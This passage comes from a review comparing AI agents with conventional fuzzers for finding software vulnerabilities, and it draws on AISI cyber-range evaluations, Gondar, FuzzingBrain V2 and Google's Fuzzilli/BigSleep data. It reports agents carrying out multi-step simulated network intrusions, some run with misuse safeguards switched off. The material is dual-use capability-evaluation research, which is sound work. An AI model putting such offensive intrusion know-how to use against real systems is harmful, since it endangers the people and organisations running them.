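The law also applies only to a fuzzer that stays the same. After the results appeared, the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that better mutations and feedback can reduce the work needed to find a flaw "by orders of magnitude". Böhme and Falk agreed that testers who stop finding vulnerabilities need smarter fuzzers. A better fuzzer changes the p_i in the formula, and the question is whether agents do more than that.

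### Agents with larger token budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has published most of the comparable data on agents. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported testing agents on their private sets of cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular's version allowed up to 1,000 turns. A tool condensed the earlier part of each attempt so the model could continue after its working memory filled up.

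AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Older models gained less from extra tokens. AISI notes that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes.

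AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts, and found that it first fell as the budget grew and then rose. They had expected the rise because, beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Someone running a fuzzer must similarly decide when to give up on a program, although a fuzzer has no plan that can go wrong.

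McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the comparison to ten models and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a secret string. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, meaning that their success rates were rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. To draw each curve, the researchers ran long attempts and recorded when each succeeded, much as Böhme and Falk inferred the results of larger fleets from the logs of single machines.

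In these tests, the software told the agents whether each submitted answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions from many fields. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. The effect was much smaller on a software-engineering test and not statistically clear on three others. Fuzzers get comparable feedback from crashes, and agents looking for memory errors get it from sanitizer reports.

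AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one other recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

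Measured this way, growth is faster than logarithmic. Using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, which corresponds to the token budget raised to the power of about 0.65. This is compatible with the logarithmic success rates, because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a person would need. The tokens required grew roughly in proportion to that time, though with a lot of scatter. Each larger budget therefore makes some longer tasks feasible. The species model has the same structure. A fuzzer that tries ten times as many inputs can expect to find flaws that are up to ten times rarer, but if only one more flaw falls in that range, the number found rises by one.

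### Longer attacks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack step by step. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. AISI acknowledges that neither range has the active defenders or alert systems of a well-protected network.

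AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens used and did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the agent. Newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the company network scenario rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6.

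In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thought that results would probably improve with more. But McFadyen and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had levelled off within this budget on The Last Ones, with an average that was high but short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they tested on that range, had also levelled off, probably because it was not capable of getting further. The three models released between these two were still improving as they used more tokens.

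Other models have since been run on the same test with the same budget. In July, the American standards agency NIST reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Even if a tenfold larger budget improved K3's result by the full 59%, it would still fall short of the American models.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. When a range has one final goal, improvement at each step can easily produce such a change from never to always, even though the change is hard to read as movement along a single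 logarithmic curve. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that completes each with a probability of 80% finishes about 1% of the time, while a model that completes each with a probability of 99% finishes 82% of the time.

### Where extra compute stops helping

Agents do not gain from extra tokens on every task. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores on general reasoning tests levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period studied. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more tokens, but the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend over time.

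This evidence has only limited relevance to finding vulnerabilities. The tests cover mathematics, science questions and reading long documents, where an agent often has no independent way to check its answer. The analysis also averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so different points on a curve can come from different models. AISI tested the effect of extra compute more directly by giving the same model larger budgets.

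Other work outside security also found limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on a broad set of tasks and found that making attempts longer stopped helping beyond some point. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because the models often could not tell which of their answers was right. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve another language model. When a task called for a different strategy from the one an agent started with, the agent mostly used extra tokens to refine the one it had.

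A vulnerability hunt can avoid the checking problem when a sanitizer confirms the result, but an agent that settles on the wrong hypothesis about a program could still waste its tokens pursuing it. The obvious remedy is to start again from scratch, which turns part of the search back into repeated sampling.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack and defence, and measured compute in dollars. The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. The defensive test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions about two simulated intrusions, which an analyst answers by searching security logs. The agents did not know their budgets. Kassianik and colleagues replayed the finished attempts to work out what each agent would have scored if stopped at $0.80 per task.

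| Model | Attack: capped at $0.80, then full budget | Defence: capped at $0.80, then full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 91.3%, 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 74.1%, 81.0% |

Two of these three models gained much more on the offensive test than on the defensive one. GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive test, mainly because it had already solved nearly all the offensive challenges for less than $0.80. In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek's full budget on the defensive test from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points. Kassianik and colleagues explain that extra money gives an attacker more room to explore and more chances to recover from a false start, whereas an investigator who has overlooked the relevant log entry tends to spend it on further searches that don't help.

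Another weakness of the defensive results is that the questions and answers have been public for years. Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without the logs or any other tool, which suggests that some of the answers were in its training data. The offensive scores depended partly on the models' safety rules. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the challenges and refused most of the others, but solved 87.2% in a later run after the developer had verified the testers' account. A low score at every budget can therefore be the result of refusals.

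Among these agents, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a relatively cheap model, behaved most like a fuzzer. It averaged 145 tool calls per challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving new challenges after more than 800 calls, whereas most other models stopped gaining at around 50. Kassianik and colleagues write that on Cybench, "interaction volume can substitute for per-call quality". But at the full budget, DeepSeek cost more per solved challenge than GPT-5.5, at $1.45 compared with $1.16.

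### Two curves with different vertical axes

Success on AISI's tasks and the number of new vulnerabilities found by fuzzing both grow roughly with the logarithm of compute. The resemblance is limited because a success rate can't exceed 100%, so an agent's curve on a fixed set of tasks must eventually flatten, however good the agent is. The supply of flaws in software has no practical limit. With no cap on tokens, the newest models have already done so well on AISI's narrower tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

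The people who set a capture-the-flag task also know that it has a solution, and the agent can reasonably assume so. Someone who examines a real program doesn't know whether another hour will reveal a flaw or the code is sound. An agent in that position may give up too soon or report a flaw that doesn't exist. Zero Energy comes closer to real conditions because nobody planted a route, but the agent still had a target and an instruction to break in.

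The same objection applies, less strongly, to the fuzzing data. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities in a suite where every program already had a known one, so their most direct evidence about "new" flaws concerns flaws that were new only to that run of the fuzzer. Google assembled the suite to evaluate fuzzers, and AISI designed its tasks for agents and human experts, so each method was scaled on problems that suit it. A fuzzer would be no use on most capture-the-flag tasks, because the goal is to find a secret string rather than cause a crash.

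The experiments also cover only a small spread of compute budgets. AISI's largest reported gain on the cyber ranges, 59% for ten times the tokens, fits a logarithmic curve and a power law with exponent 0.2 equally well. After another tenfold increase, a starting score of 100 would have risen to 218 on the logarithmic curve and about 252 on the power law. Experimenters would need precise results over several more factors of ten to tell the two apart, and on a 32-step range the agent would probably complete every step before then.

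Even a precisely logarithmic curve would be weak evidence of how an agent searches. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with a simple baseline that draws many independent solutions and keeps the best. Suppose one player draws ten solutions and another draws one. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with odds of ten to one. On the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, this is a lead of 400 points, and each further factor of ten adds another 400. The baseline's Elo rating therefore rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, even though it learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Across four non-security benchmarks and budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the agents kept improving, but their curves eventually bent below a straight line.

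### When a better searcher has a steeper curve

The test with the constant k can still distinguish between two logarithmic curves. If a fuzzer finds F(c) = a + b log(c) flaws, then

F(kc) = a + b log(c) + b log(k)

so a guide that makes every attempt k times as useful adds the same number of flaws at every budget. The two curves run parallel. If the agent's curve is steeper, its lead grows with the budget and no single k will do.

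In the example where each flaw is ten times rarer than the one before, a guide that makes every flaw ten times easier to hit adds about one flaw to the total, whether the fuzzer tries a million inputs or a billion. Suppose the guide instead halves the number of bits the fuzzer must guess to hit each flaw, so that a one-in-100 flaw becomes one in ten and a one-in-a-million flaw becomes one in 1,000. The fuzzer then finds about 12 flaws in a million inputs, up from 5.7, and 18 in a billion, up from 8.7. Without the guide, it would need about two million times as many inputs to find the 12 flaws and about two billion times as many to find the 18.

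No experiment described so far plots an agent and a fuzzer on the same axes, so the closest evidence compares newer agents with older ones. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, it estimates that the frontier of time horizons has risen about 60% more steeply with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A constant advantage per token would not produce this difference if every model converted tokens into longer horizons in the same way.

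The steepening is less dramatic in ratios. The model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours improved by a factor of six, and the frontier, which went from 2 hours to 14, improved by a factor of seven. The gap between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but most of that growth would have occurred even if both had improved by the same factor. AISI bases the 60% estimate on a small number of models. It also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, so progress does not reduce the compute needed for every task by the same factor.

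McFadyen and colleagues separated improvement into reach, token use and reliability. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, then measured how many tokens the solutions took and how often the attempts succeeded. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three measures, and the tasks that came within reach tended to be harder. Across all the benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than token use. An agent that only worked faster would show the opposite pattern. However, they measured reach within a fixed budget, so a large enough gain in speed could also bring a new task within reach.

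These results count against the view that a better model is equivalent to the old one with a fixed multiple of the compute. They don't establish a difference in kind, because the models all work in the same loop of reading, acting and checking. If a steeper curve were enough, Claude Mythos Preview would differ in kind from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and few people on either side of the dispute would say so. Improvements to fuzzers also steepen their curves, and feedback on each correct byte does so far more than any change AISI has measured between models.

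We would therefore expect a steeper curve from any search algorithm that makes better use of information about the problem. Because a constant k doesn't fit the results, the simplest version of the view that agents are fuzzers with more compute is wrong, but agents could still be fuzzers with a language model as a much better guide for the search.

The shape of a curve also doesn't show which flaws were found. A fuzzer and an agent could each find ten flaws for the same money, and one more with every tenfold increase in spending, yet have none in common. Their curves would be identical, but more compute might never lead the fuzzer to the flaws the agent found. Detecting this requires running both on the same program and comparing the lists of flaws.

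## Controlled experiments that compare the two

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 known flaws, both alone and together with language-model agents. They built the combined system, Gondar, themselves.

Java prevents most memory errors, so these flaws occur instead at sinks, the places where a program does something sensitive, such as running a system command, opening a file or rebuilding an object from stored data. An attacker who controls the data reaching a sink might, for example, make the program write a file outside the intended folder. Jazzer's sanitizers monitor these calls and give the fuzzer feedback when an input comes closer to setting off a sanitizer, much like the byte-by-byte feedback that makes a 32-bit value easy to match. Fleischer and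 colleagues recorded whether an input reached the sink and whether it set off the sanitizer. They call a flaw "exploited" if an input sets off the sanitizer, although this only proves that the flaw is real.

The flaws span 22 open-source projects and 12 categories. Nineteen are published flaws from real software, and 20 come from the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's competition for autonomous bug-finding systems, which ended in 2025. The researchers injected the other 15 themselves, modelling them on real flaws.

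### Thirty-three times the compute, the same eight flaws

In the standard run, Jazzer had three processor cores for 12 hours on each harness. In the large run it had 50 cores for 24 hours on each, about 33 times as many core-hours and more than seven years of processor time in total. With the extra compute it reached 29 of the vulnerable sinks instead of 26, but it triggered the same eight flaws.

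Even in the large run, Jazzer never reached 46% of the flaws, and it reached another 39% without triggering them. Fleischer and colleagues examined the 21 flaws that it reached but did not trigger, and found that 18 required input meeting conditions too intricate for mutation to satisfy, even with the sanitizer's hints. More time helped little because coverage stopped growing much early on. Half of the targets reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes, and 70% did so within six hours.

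Böhme and Falk's logarithmic law implies that five doublings of compute should find new flaws. Under the species formula behind the law, if each of the other 46 flaws had even a 1% chance of turning up in the standard run, 33 such runs should find about 13 of them. Jazzer found none, so its chance of finding them must generally be lower than that. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a shorter account of the study by the group that won DARPA's competition, calls this "a semantic gap, not a resource gap". The experiment supports that description for budgets up to 33 times the usual one.

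### What the agents added

Gondar first lists every sink in a project. The 22 projects had 8,262 candidates, and a series of checks that take little compute, followed by a language model, cut these to 383, which still included 52 of the 54 flaws. One agent then reads the code that leads from the harness to a sink and writes inputs meant to reach it. Another agent takes inputs that reach a sink and tries to make them trigger the flaw. Jazzer runs alongside on three cores for 12 hours and mutates the inputs the agents produce.

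| System | Flaws triggered (of 54) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, standard run | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, large run | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer with each flaw's location | 12 | $98 |
| Simple agent with each flaw's location, no fuzzer | 16 | $117 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 (open model) | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Plain fuzzing was good value for the easy flaws. The standard Jazzer run cost about $12 per flaw triggered and Gondar with GLM-5 cost about $11, but Gondar kept finding flaws after Jazzer had stopped.

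The experiment also gives a lower bound on k, the constant by which an agent would multiply a fuzzer's compute if the agent were only a better guide. Gondar's cheapest version, which used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, triggered 29 flaws for $148. Jazzer had still triggered only eight after $3,264, so k must be above 22. Showing that no constant fits would require running Gondar at several budgets.

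The agents needed very few tries to reach a sink. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53 of the 88 paths that Gondar gave it, 48 of them with its first input. Fleischer and colleagues traced 30 of these solutions to details the model had read in the code and the other 23 to general knowledge, mostly of common file formats. This is close to how the idealised searcher behaves, reading a value in the source and getting it right in one try.

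Triggering the flaws took more trial and error. Each model's first input succeeded in at most 38% of attempts, while the three strongest models succeeded in 61% to 70% after revising their inputs and fuzzing around them. Short fuzzing runs triggered the flaw in 17% to 43% of the cases where an agent had failed on its own.

Fleischer and colleagues also tested Gondar with parts removed, running it on GPT-5. Without the agent that triggers flaws, Gondar triggered 18 flaws instead of 37. Without the agent that finds a way to the sinks, it reached 29 vulnerable sinks instead of 42. Seven flaws were triggered only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. In Apache ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating groups of servers, the agent built archive files that were almost right, and Jazzer's mutations of those files triggered the flaw.

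Those seven flaws are good evidence that each method supplies something the other lacks at these budgets, but weaker evidence about what that something is. A mutation costs almost nothing, while each input from the triggering agent cost about 20 cents to write, not counting the analysis behind it. A sensible tester would combine a few expensive, well-chosen inputs with millions of cheap ones even if both methods were the same kind of search.

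### How fair the contest was

Gondar triggered 35 flaws that Jazzer missed, and 27 of them required a strict input format, such as a ZIP archive, an XML document or a Java class file. Testers usually help a fuzzer with such formats by giving it valid sample files and a grammar, but Jazzer had only its default settings and whatever samples OSS-Fuzz already held, which for some projects was none. A format-aware fuzzer might therefore have found many of the flaws Jazzer missed, although someone would have had to prepare it for each format, while Gondar's agents worked the formats out for themselves. The other eight flaws are harder to attribute to Jazzer's lack of preparation. Three needed several interactions in the right order, one involved computing a hash, and four lay where Jazzer's instrumentation gave it no guidance.

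Jazzer was also the only fuzzer in the study. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy complained that it left out stronger fuzzers and several academic analysis tools. Gondar had a small advantage because it works on one category of flaw at a time, which the user names.

The most even comparison gave both Jazzer and the simple agent the location of each flaw. Jazzer triggered 12 flaws, while the agent triggered 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The difference is much smaller than the one between 8 and 41, though the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than $19 worth of model calls.

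Fleischer and colleagues built both Gondar and the benchmark used to test it, and the models may have seen some of the flaws in training. Descriptions, patches or related material were public for 22 of the 54 flaws, though only one had a public input that might resemble the one needed to trigger it. The other 32 were unpublished. Even if the model triggered all 22 flaws with public material from memory, Gondar's best run would have triggered at least 19 of the unpublished ones, more than twice Jazzer's total.

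It is less clear whether Jazzer alone found any flaws that the combination missed. Jazzer found eight flaws and missed 35, which makes 43 in total, two more than Gondar's best run triggered. Either that run missed two flaws that Jazzer found alone, or the 35 include some that Gondar triggered only with other models.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and its successors

DARPA's competition tested entrants on a benchmark that none of them had built. In the final, autonomous systems searched real open-source C and Java software in which DARPA had planted flaws that no team had seen. The leading teams combined methods. An early version of Gondar was a major part of Team Atlanta's Java module, where it found seven planted flaws and three previously unknown ones. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Theori, which came third, used static analysis to flag possible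 flaws, had a model rate each as likely or unlikely, and passed only the top fifth to a costly agent.

In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a new system on the 40 C and C++ flaws from the final. It found 36. In the competition, Team Atlanta had found 29, and the first version of FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, had found 14. This is not a fair ranking, because the new system used later models, Sheng and colleagues gave it the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw, and they had already competed on the same set.

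Their removal tests are more informative. FuzzingBrain V2 has two fuzzers. A background fuzzer explores the program broadly, starting from model-written inputs. A targeted fuzzer works on one suspected flaw at a time, testing an agent's attempts to trigger it and mutating those that fail. In the paper's record of discoveries, the background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 flaws. Without it, the system still found 35, but more slowly. Without the targeted fuzzer, the system found 19, and none of the 12 flaws that Sheng and colleagues classed as hardest. The full system found nine of those 12, all through the targeted fuzzer.

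The agents could reach nearly everything the background fuzzer found, and much of what they found was beyond its reach. In the Gondar result, by contrast, plain fuzzing was indispensable for seven flaws. The comparison between the agents and the background fuzzer is also limited to short runs, since no test lasted more than four hours and fuzzers often run for months.

One of the hardest flaws appears only when a date contains a leap second, the extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to a minute. The program rejects most such dates but accepts certain historical leap seconds. The agent saw from an execution trace that the program was rejecting its inputs, then tried historical leap seconds one after another until one worked. Like a fuzzer, it used trial and error, but on a short list of dates that only someone who knows about leap seconds would think to compile.

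The agents relied on feedback as much as AFL does. When Sheng and colleagues removed the tools that show which code has run, the system found 28 flaws instead of 36, and only one of the hardest instead of nine.

Sheng and colleagues also ran the system on software in current use, including a library that converts text between encodings. The library's existing OSS-Fuzz harness always provided an output buffer that was large enough. An agent noticed a variant of the function that lets the caller choose the buffer's size, and the system built a harness for it. Within 12 minutes it had confirmed an overflow. A conventional fuzzer could presumably have found the same flaw with that harness, so the obstacle was probably the old harness more than fuzzing itself.

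### From writing inputs to running the whole search

In other experiments, the model does a different share of the work. The smallest share is proposing some of the inputs. Lin (2025), in *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback*, attached GPT-4 to AFL++ and favoured inputs that made the program behave in a new way, even if they covered no new code. After 72 hours on three programs, the combination had found seven, nine and six bugs, compared with five, seven and four for AFL++ alone. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck. With the open model LLaMA-3-70B instead of GPT-4, the combination found 11 bugs in one program rather than nine, although fewer of the inputs were valid.

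Lin reports a failure on `openssl speed`, a program that measures how fast a computer runs cryptographic algorithms. It computes a lot but parses no complex input, so a model's knowledge of input formats helps little. This limit is plausible, but the evidence comes from one researcher using models that the leading systems of 2026 have far surpassed.

A language model can also write the fuzzer. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) starts with a short program that generates random text and improves it with a genetic algorithm. In each generation, a language model rewrites parts of the surviving programs, completes them from a cut-off point or splices two of them together. The algorithm then runs the new programs and keeps the set whose inputs together cover the most code in the software under test. The resulting program generates inputs without further use of the model.

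ELFuzz reached up to 418.5% more coverage than earlier methods and triggered up to 216.7% more artificial bugs. It also found five previously unknown bugs in cvc5, a constraint solver, in 14 days. Of all these systems, ELFuzz best fits the view that a language model is another heuristic, because its evolutionary loop is much like AFL's, with the model replacing the random mutation step. But ELFuzz searches among programs instead of input files, and random changes to a program's text would mostly break the program.

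In *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents compiled 20 C and C++ libraries, wrote harnesses and sample inputs, and judged the crashes, while a conventional fuzzer did the searching. FuzzAgent covered 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz and found 102 new bugs, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library. In one example from zlib, a compression library, a harness never set an optional file header. Only the harness could set the header, so no input could reach the code that handles it. An agent identified the missing call and revised the harness, which extended what the fuzzer could reach without changing how it searches.

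In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 do the whole search, starting from old bug reports for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each report, the agents worked out the underlying mistake, looked for places where programmers might have repeated it, and wrote test programs to check. In about a month, they went through some 750 reports and found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. Starting from the same V8 reports, they found 19 more in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate.

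In one case, the old bug was a count that could grow too large for the 16-bit field that stored it. The agents found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler, the one for WebAssembly. Mutating the old JavaScript test would not have found the new bug, because the two bugs involve the same mistake but share no code or input. Park and Yun compared versions of their system with one another, not with a fuzzer, so any comparison with V8's own fuzzers has to come from production records.

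They did measure how much the old reports helped. With $1,000 at each of three levels of reasoning effort, the system found nine bugs in total with the reports and two without them. When they reran the system five times on each of the reports that had led to 21 bugs, the most reliable version found the same bug again in only 32 of 105 runs. Repeating a run was therefore worthwhile even with the right starting point, as it is with a fuzzer.

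### The model or the machinery around it

Fleischer and colleagues ran the simple agent and Gondar with the same two Gemini models, varying the model and the machinery separately. The table shows how many of the 54 flaws each combination triggered.

| Model | Simple agent with each flaw's location | Gondar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 41 |

Gondar found 14 more flaws than the simple agent when both used the weaker model, and 25 more when both used the stronger one. Switching to the stronger model added four flaws to the simple agent's total and 15 to Gondar's. Gondar's machinery and the stronger model each helped more when combined with the other, so neither can be given a fixed share of the credit. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that dividing up the problem, "not raw LLM capability", drives the results. This goes too far, because Gondar with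 Gemini 2.5 Pro also spent about 160 times as much on model calls as the simple agent did. Much of that went on sinks that turned out to be harmless, which the simple agent did not have to consider. But a simple agent with a larger budget might also have done better, and the study did not test one.

Sheng and colleagues compared FuzzingBrain V2 with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the models FuzzingBrain V2 uses. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 flaws, while Claude Code found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance on each. In FuzzAgent, the model and the system around it mattered about equally. Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with the newer GLM-5.2 raised branch coverage by 18%, and removing the agent that works out what is blocking the fuzzer lowered it by about as much.

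With a stronger model, an elaborate system of agents may be unnecessary. Park and Yun compared their four-stage team of agents with a single agent that received nearly the same instructions. On 100 old bug reports at the highest level of effort, the team found nine bugs for $2,846 and the single agent found eight for $1,189. With about $1,000 each, the single agent found eight and the team found three. The single agent often divided the work among its own helpers, although nobody had laid out the stages for it.

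Weak models did badly in Park and Yun's system. Google's open model Gemma 4 found no bugs in 100 reports, and GLM-5.1 found one in 27. Yet GLM-5, from the same family, triggered 35 of 54 flaws in Gondar. It probably did better there because Gondar gives its agents the target sink and the category of flaw, and uses a fuzzer to finish near misses. In Park and Yun's system, the model has to form the hypothesis itself.

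*Look Here, Then Decide* (November 2026) puts the most emphasis on machinery. De Wachter and colleagues used a model with about four billion parameters, very small by current standards, that scores the permitted answers to a question instead of writing text. On its own, the model was poor at recognising flaws. It correctly ranked a vulnerable function against a harmless one about 73% of the time, but against the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

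They therefore used the model only to decide what to examine first. Conventional programs searched more than 4,000 projects for suspicious code, such as a check that a programmer had added in one place and forgotten in a similar one, and the model ranked the results. The campaign confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. On 75 published flaws from other projects, however, the ranking put only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many near the top as a random order would have. The campaign's own lists gave a higher figure of 7.5, but this overstates the effect because reviewers read those lists from the top and De Wachter and colleagues counted only lists that contained a confirmed flaw.

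Most of the published flaws that the system missed never reached the model. The conventional programs flagged only 29 of the 75, and limits on list length removed 11 of those. De Wachter and colleagues suggest that the design of the surrounding system matters more than the size of the model, but they did not test models of different sizes in the full search. The 187 flaws are not the work of a small model alone, because stronger coding agents checked and proved them. The campaign found nothing in the mature, heavily fuzzed code that it covered.

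## The record on software in everyday use

Google runs both a fuzzer and an agent on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which allows the comparison missing from Park and Yun's experiment. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, examines six months of bug reports from both tools. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs and runs them in the engine. The agent, BigSleep, is instructed to review new changes to V8's code and write a test program for any bug it finds.

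Fuzzilli and BigSleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on a change within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. Both pass their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted reports from April to September 2026, because BigSleep's automatic pipeline only started in April.

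### Three counts of the same reports

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads the first count partly because it initially reported many mistakes in V8's configuration, such as a mechanism that didn't yet block unsafe settings properly. These mistakes were real but had little effect on users' security. Among reports labelled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli leads by almost two to one.

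That second count includes many duplicates. ClusterFuzz identifies repeated crashes by a signature derived from the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and one bug can produce slightly different signatures. On 11 May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it later the same day because the crash no longer occurred, although no developer had touched the report. A fix for another report of the same bug had most likely removed this crash too.

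Groß therefore preferred the third count. It includes a vulnerability only if at least one code change lists the report as fixed, and it excludes reports marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. About a fifth of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and nearly half of BigSleep's meet these criteria.

Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep. If each of the 82 fixed vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either tool, a gap of eight or more would occur over 40% of the time. The third count may also favour the faster tool, because when both tools report the same flaw, the developer will probably cite the earlier report and close the later one.

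### Flaws that only one tool found

In the bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a flaw soon after the first report, so the other tool may never have a chance to find it. Project Zero therefore ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both tools could in theory find roughly 60% of them.

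The second figure comes closer to measuring what each tool can find. Even at 60%, four flaws in ten could be found by only one of the tools. Groß concludes that fuzzing and language models remain complementary and recommends that software makers use both.

Partial overlap is weaker evidence of a difference in kind than it looks, because two copies of the same unreliable tool would also find different flaws. If a tool finds each flaw with probability p, two independent copies both find a share p² of the flaws, and at least one finds 2p − p². The overlap, meaning the share of found flaws that both copies find, is therefore p/(2 − p). Park and Yun's agents rediscovered a V8 bug in 32 of 105 reruns, about 30%. Two copies with that success rate on every bug would overlap by only 18%. An overlap of 60% would require a success rate of 75%.

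To show that Fuzzilli can't find a flaw, someone would have to run it many times without success, much as Fleischer and colleagues did when they gave Jazzer 33 times the usual compute. The configuration mistakes that BigSleep reported are a more direct sign of a difference in kind, because a broken safety setting doesn't normally make a generated JavaScript program crash.

V8 is also a hard target on which to outdo a fuzzer. Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines, and V8's developers have a mature system for running it. Jazzer had no such preparation in the Java experiment, where Gondar far outperformed it. Fuzzing specialists have given few kinds of software as much attention as JavaScript engines, so an agent probably adds more elsewhere than the tie on V8 suggests. Groß leaves other targets to future work.

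### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Two projects that tried Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 came to very different conclusions about it. One was curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report on the model's scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

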